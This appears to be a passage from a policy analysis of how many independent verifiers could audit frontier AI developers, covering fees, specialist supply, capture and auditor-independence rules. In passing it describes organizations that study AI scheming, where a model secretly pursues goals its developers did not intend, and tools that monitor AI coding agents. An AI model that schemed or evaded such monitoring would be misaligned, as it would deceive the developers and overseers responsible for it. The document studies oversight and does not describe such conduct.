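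Insurers could compete by being lenient too. An insurer that wants to grow quickly can set premiums too low for a risk that probably won't materialize for years, much as rating agencies understated the risk of bonds. State insurance regulators would have to make insurers hold enough capital, but nobody has the loss data to calculate how much is enough. An insurance policy also pays only when the developer is legally liable, so the law would have to specify who is liable when a customer misuses a model. Ball's proposal would remove that liability for certified developers, which would give insurers much less reason to check them.

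Insurance does not determine how many verifiers there should be. Insurers could hire from a market of licensed verifiers or all rely on one body, as the nuclear industry's mutual insurer relies on INPO.

### Capture of the single body

Opponents of an AI self-regulatory organization expect developers to end up controlling it. Developers would supply its money and much of its expertise, and they could steer its benchmarks towards dangers that their own models already handle well. Dealers' past influence over the NASD's disciplinary committees gives opponents reason to worry. Supporters can point to the independent board majority that Hassabis proposes, and a government supervisor could approve the body's rules, as the SEC does for FINRA.

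Board seats for independent members are a limited safeguard when those members depend on industry staff to explain the results. Letting a university or government laboratory rerun a sample of the body's assessments on the same models would be a better safeguard, because a captured body would then find it harder to hide lenient work.

Having several verifiers does not remove the risk of capture either, because the same agency licenses them all. Under the FRONTIER Act, one Under Secretary, appointed by the Secretary of Commerce, would decide who may verify and when to revoke a license. An administration that wanted lighter oversight could license weak applicants and decline to investigate complaints, and every IVO would notice. Expert panels could advise the Under Secretary on licensing and GAO could report problems to Congress, but neither could overrule the Under Secretary's decisions.

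## How many verifiers the frontier AI sector could sustain

A market for verifiers needs developers that have to hire one, fees that cover the cost of the work, and enough people who can do it. Rough estimates of all three suggest that the sector could sustain a small number of verifiers.

### Who would have to hire one

The FRONTIER Act would require an IVO only for developers that exceed its top revenue and spending thresholds and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers rarely publish how much computing power they use, so several entries in this table are judgements.

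| Company | Model above 10²⁶ calculations? | Above the money thresholds? | Would need an IVO? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Almost certainly | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Probably | Yes | Probably |
| xAI | Almost certainly | Yes, if counted with its owner, SpaceX | Probably |
| Microsoft, Amazon | Unclear for their own models | Yes | Uncertain |
| Nvidia | Unclear | Probably | Uncertain |
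| Alibaba, ByteDance | Unclear | Probably | Uncertain, and hard to enforce |

That makes five likely clients and five uncertain ones. Other counts are similar. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), four companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its first Frontier Risk Report. The same four signed the White House accord, along with Nvidia and xAI, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Six clients is therefore a reasonable starting point.

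State laws add little to this. California's SB 53, a 2025 transparency law, puts its heaviest duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, according to the National Law Review. MultiState (2025) lists OpenAI, Google and Anthropic among the companies the law covers. An earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030, but the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee notes that this requirement was dropped when the bill was narrowed.

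Chinese developers could add to demand for verification if Congress made access to American customers depend on it. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, suggests barring American cloud companies from offering a closed foreign model unless the industry's self-regulatory body has certified it. But a Chinese company might rather lose those customers than give American inspectors access to its systems.

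### Who could do the work

METR is the best-known candidate. It studies what AI agents can do on their own, whether they might act against their developers' wishes, and whether anyone would notice. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that it had around 35 employees, advertised salaries of up to $503,000 and secured about $71 million in commitments over six months. Impala's *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC*, a data page for grantmakers, puts its 2025 budget at only about $8.2 million.

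METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, says the organization is short of talent rather than money. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, she writes that METR competes with AI companies for staff, and that their rising pay makes recruitment harder. METR's website names 25 technical staff. Some of its people used to work at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which has contributed to criticism of its independence, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026).

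METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, though it uses large amounts of free access to their models. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer evidently pays its IVO, so METR would have to change this policy, stay out, or get its fees from a common fund.

Apollo Research specializes in studying scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. It says in *About Apollo* that it ran evaluations for all the major laboratories in 2025. In December 2024 it was still looking for long-term donors, and its leaders were spending much of their time on fundraising (Apollo Research, 2024). It has since become a for-profit public benefit corporation (a company with a stated social mission) and raised money from investors, because it did not think a nonprofit could keep up with demand (Apollo Research, 2026).

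However, Apollo may not want to become a full-time verifier. *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) ranks evaluations as the second priority of Apollo's scheming research, after work on how scheming arises. Apollo also sells Watcher, a tool that monitors AI coding agents. If a developer used Watcher, Apollo would have a financial interest in finding that the developer's monitoring was adequate, much as hospital accreditors have an interest in the success of their consulting clients.

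Irregular, which specializes in cybersecurity tests, announced $80 million in funding in September 2025. It has worked for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so as a verifier it would bring experience but also commercial ties to those developers. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), founded by OpenAI's former policy chief Miles Brundage, develops standards for auditing and does not intend to become an auditor itself. At its launch in January 2026, it was seeking $13 million to support 14 staff for two years, and its donors included employees of frontier developers.

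The large accounting firms have far more money and staff. They know how to check records and internal controls, which suits the compliance audits in Illinois and in the FRONTIER Act, but they would have to hire or train people to test models for dangerous abilities. They also have business ties to developers. PwC became a reseller of OpenAI's products in 2024, and Deloitte agreed in 2025 to make Anthropic's Claude available to more than 470,000 of its staff. Accenture, a consulting firm, sells services built on Claude, and its AI business, Faculty, is one of the outside evaluators Anthropic has chosen, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

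Governments employ many of the remaining specialists. Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is smaller. Both compete with private verifiers for staff, though not for clients. They could be more useful re-checking private verifiers' work than replacing those verifiers.

Many organizations have an interest in verification, but hardly any could assess a whole frontier developer today. In *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom*, Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024) warned that a shortage of qualified auditors would make AI audits slower and more expensive, and that lawmakers could not assume the auditing capacity would exist.

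### What several verifiers would cost

Suppose each verifier needs a core of 40 specialists to design tests, run secure computers and study new dangers, however many clients it has, plus another 15 specialists for each client. Thomas suggests about $1 million a year as a benchmark for an AI engineer's pay, so the core costs $40 million a year and each client adds $15 million. These figures are illustrative and leave out computing and office costs.

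With K clients that each pay a fee f, a cost per client of v and a fixed cost of F, the number of verifiers that can break even is

N = K(f − v)/F

If six clients each pay $30 million, $90 million remains after the cost of the client teams, enough for two cores (6 × 15/40 = 2.25). At $60 million each, they could support six cores (6 × 45/40 = 6.75). The table gives the fee needed to support each number of verifiers.

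| Verifiers | Specialists needed | Total yearly cost | Break-even fee per developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 | $130M | $21.7M |
| 2 | 170 | $170M | $28.3M |
| 3 | 210 | $210M | $35M |
| 4 | 250 | $250M | $41.7M |
| 6 | 330 | $330M | $55M |

Developers could afford any of these fees. OpenAI reportedly had about $13 billion in revenue in 2025, and $60 million is less than 0.5% of that. It is 1.8% of the average $3.3 billion a year that the smallest developer in the FRONTIER Act's top tier would spend on AI. For comparison, General Electric paid its auditor, KPMG, more than $140 million in 2017. Six AI verifiers would together cost about a quarter as much as FINRA does.

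The $1 million benchmark may also be too high. METR's highest advertised salary is about half that, and AVERI's fundraising target works out to roughly $460,000 per employee per year, including non-salary expenses. At $500,000 per specialist, a $30 million fee would support six verifiers instead of two.

In a voluntary system, by contrast, developers can refuse to pay. If they offered only $10 million each, the fee would not cover the cost of the 15 people assigned to each developer, and no verifier of this kind could survive on fees. California's IVOs may therefore be much smaller, do less thorough work, or depend on donations.

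A verifier also has to do better than break even, because it needs future profits to protect if it is to stay honest. At a fee of $30 million, one verifier with all six clients would make a profit of $50 million a year. Two would make only $5 million each, because the second core costs another $40 million. For two commercial verifiers to value their licenses, the law would have to allow fees well above the minimum. Nonprofits have less use for profit but still need reserves.

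### Two hundred specialists

Higher fees cannot quickly increase the number of experienced specialists. If 200 qualified people are available and six client teams of 15 take 90 of them, the remaining 110 can staff only two cores of 40. Doubling the fee would not change this, and verifiers would mostly bid up the pay of the same 200 people.

The figure of 200 is a guess and may be too high. METR and the British institute together have about 125 technical staff, but many of them do research they would not want to give up, and the British institute's staff already have government jobs. If only 120 people were available, even one verifier of this size would be ten people short.

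More developers would bring in more fees but also use up more specialists, so the two limits pull in opposite directions.

| Developers | Verifiers that $30M fees could support | Verifiers that 200 specialists could staff |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 | 3 | 1 |

The lower number in each row is the limit, so under these assumptions the sector could sustain at most two verifiers. Connecticut's cap of five is unlikely to matter if its IVOs try to do work of this depth on frontier models.

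Smaller teams would allow more verifiers. METR has put six people inside Anthropic with access similar to that of the company's own risk staff, according to NDTV. That is nearly a quarter of the technical staff METR lists. Apollo's pilot with OpenAI also used six evaluators, over four months, according to a November 2026 notice from Apollo Research. With six people per client, 200 specialists could staff four verifiers if each had the same core of 40, or eight if each had a core of 20.

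Six people may be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says they "cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects such a team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, and points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. Krell works in an industry that sells security services, but his comparison with banks is fair because Anthropic had already made it. A supervisor that licensed eight verifiers with tiny teams might increase competition but reduce the amount of verification.

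The supply of specialists can grow. If it rose by 20% a year and all the newcomers went to verifiers, 200 people would become 240 after one year, enough for three verifiers, and about 346 after three years, enough for six. METR has hired from leading doctoral programs, and developers employ many people with the right skills. But developers are hiring too, and their former employees may have to avoid work involving their old employer for a while. European device certifiers found that a deadline can arrive before there are enough staff to meet it.

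AI tools could also reduce the number of people each assessment needs. METR already uses models for its engineering and research. But using such tools would make verifiers more dependent on their clients' products, so a careful verifier would avoid relying on a developer's own model to check that developer.

### What the second and third verifier add

The break-even formula assumes that fees stay the same when another verifier enters, but they may change. Timothy Bresnahan and Peter Reiss studied this possibility in *Entry and Competition in Concentrated Markets* (1991). Using data from 202 isolated American towns, they estimated how many residents a town needed to support one, two, three or more doctors, dentists, pharmacists, plumbers and tire dealers.

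A town needed about 500 people to support one tire dealer, about 1,800 to support two and 3,400 to support three. The number of residents needed per dealer therefore rose from about 500 to roughly 900 with two dealers and 1,100 with three, but hardly increased after that. Competition probably cut the profit on each sale, mostly when the second and third dealers arrived, so each dealer needed more customers. Plumbers were an exception, since even the second plumber made little difference.

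Suppose verifiers behaved like tire dealers, and a lone verifier charged each client $60 million, which is $45 million more than the cost of the team serving that client. If lower margins explain the whole pattern among tire dealers, a second verifier would push the fee down to about $40 million, and a third to about $34 million. Three verifiers sharing six clients would need a fee of $35 million per client to break even, so the third would narrowly fail. The market would then support two verifiers, compared with six if the fee did not fall as verifiers entered. If the lone verifier charged $30 million, a second could not survive.

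A supervisor could prevent this by setting a minimum fee, as Gujarat did for its auditors. Developers would then not get lower prices, but saving a developer $20 million a year is a poor reason to have competing verifiers. Bresnahan and Reiss's results also show only how many rivals are needed to lower prices, which may not be the number needed to make verifiers strict.

A second verifier would make verification stricter mainly by allowing the supervisor to dismiss the first. Company auditing suggests that dismissal may be possible only with more than two verifiers. Eight large firms dominated the auditing of big companies in the 1980s. Mergers and the collapse of Arthur Andersen left four by 2002, and GAO found in *Audits of Public Companies* (2008) that these four audited 98% of American public companies with more than $1 billion in revenue.

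In 2005 KPMG, one of the four large auditors, admitted to fraud in selling illegal tax shelters. Prosecutors let it avoid a trial in exchange for $456 million and changes to its business. Many saw the fear of being left with only three large auditors as one reason. If governments hesitate to risk losing one auditor out of four, they will find it hard to close one verifier out of two. The remaining verifier would have to take on three more developers and find 45 specialists to cover them, though it could presumably hire those specialists from the closed verifier.

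Clients also have fewer firms to choose from than the market contains. A large company often can't hire one of the four auditors because it has bought consulting services from that firm. Similarly, a developer that used one of three verifiers to help design its safety tests would have only two left.

### When one client supplies a third of the income

The code of the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants limits how much an audit firm can depend on one client's fees. If a public-interest client, such as a listed company, provides more than 15% of the firm's fees two years running, the firm must tell the client's board and consider having an outside accountant review the audit before the firm gives its opinion. After five such years, the firm normally has to resign. Britain sets its limit for these clients at 10%.

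A verifier whose clients all pay the same needs at least seven of them to keep each below 15% of its income, because six would each supply 16.7%. Even a single verifier serving all six clients in the frontier sector would therefore fail the test. If two verifiers split the clients evenly, each client would supply a third of its verifier's income. With six verifiers, each would have one client.

Income from other clients would make a verifier less dependent on each developer. If each developer pays $30 million, a verifier needs $200 million in fees to keep each one at 15% of the total. A single verifier with six frontier clients would be $20 million short, which it could make up with seven smaller clients paying $3 million each. If two verifiers split the six equally, each would be $110 million short and need 37 such smaller clients. The large accounting firms would easily meet the 15% threshold.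 A $30 million fee is less than 0.05% of Deloitte's worldwide revenue of about $70 billion, although we can infer little from this about how much the partners in charge of that client depend on it.

A client's share of a verifier's income matters mainly because a dissatisfied client can leave. Suppose a harsh report raises the chance of losing that client by 30 percentage points. The report would then reduce expected income by 4.3% for a verifier with seven equal clients and by 10% for one with three. A compulsory single body with six members would risk no income, even though each member supplies 16.7% of its budget, because none of them can take its fees elsewhere. Two verifiers would also risk no income if the supervisor assigned their clients and set their fees. The accountants' limit was written for firms whose clients can dismiss them, so exceeding it is a serious objection to letting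 clients choose their verifier, but a much weaker one to assigning verifiers or having a single body.

Members can still press for a smaller budget, as the history of self-regulatory organizations shows. Thomas would reduce that influence by funding his proposed body through a charge on companies that provide computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers. The law would set upper and lower limits on the charge. The same fund could pay several verifiers and would let METR take part without accepting money from the developers it examines.

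Having more clients makes a verifier more financially independent, but it also gives each developer a reason to share less with it. Anthropic gives METR's team access to most of its internal systems but withholds the architecture of its models, partly because evaluators may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. The team works separately even from METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

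Keeping client teams apart takes more staff. Suppose secrecy meant that ten of the 40 core specialists could no longer serve all clients, so each client team needed ten of its own instead. The core would shrink to 30, but each team would grow to 25. Six teams would take 150 of the 200 specialists, leaving enough for only one core. The strictest protection for trade secrets could therefore produce a monopoly, because there would be too few specialists for a second verifier. Government could allow more sharing by making leaks a serious offence, or by letting verifiers share test methods while keeping clients' data apart.

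### A lead verifier with specialists

Verifiers could save staff by sharing specialists. Suppose 20 of the 40 people in each core are generalists, ten work on cybersecurity and ten on biological weapons. Each lead verifier could employ only the 20 generalists and subcontract the specialist work to one shared cybersecurity laboratory and one shared biology laboratory. Six client teams would still take 90 people and the two laboratories 20, leaving 90 people, enough for four leads instead of two.

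Anthropic's current arrangements resemble this, except that Anthropic hires each evaluator itself. METR has the widest access, while SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. NDTV reports that SecureBio, unlike METR, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. If METR were the lead verifier and SecureBio its subcontractor, SecureBio could report to METR first, so Anthropic could not keep an unwelcome finding from the people writing the overall verdict.

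But as with shared subcontractors under the FRONTIER Act, all four leads would repeat the biology laboratory's mistakes, and replacing one lead with another would not help. The supervisor may also find it harder to dismiss the laboratory than any of the leads, since every assessment in the country would need it.

Companies already share suppliers. Meta and Google both had incidents during model tests in 2026 that involved the same supplier, Irregular, though this does not show that Irregular was at fault in either case. A weakness in one supplier's test environment could affect several developers at once, and suspending the supplier during an investigation would interrupt testing for all of them.

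Two laboratories in each field would reduce this risk. They would need 40 specialists instead of 20, leaving 70 people for generalist work, enough to staff three leads with ten to spare. The whole system would cost $190 million a year, or about $32 million per developer, which is less than the cost of three fully staffed verifiers. The supervisor would also have to keep the leads from all choosing the same laboratory, for example by assigning the laboratories and having the second one repeat some of the first one's tests.
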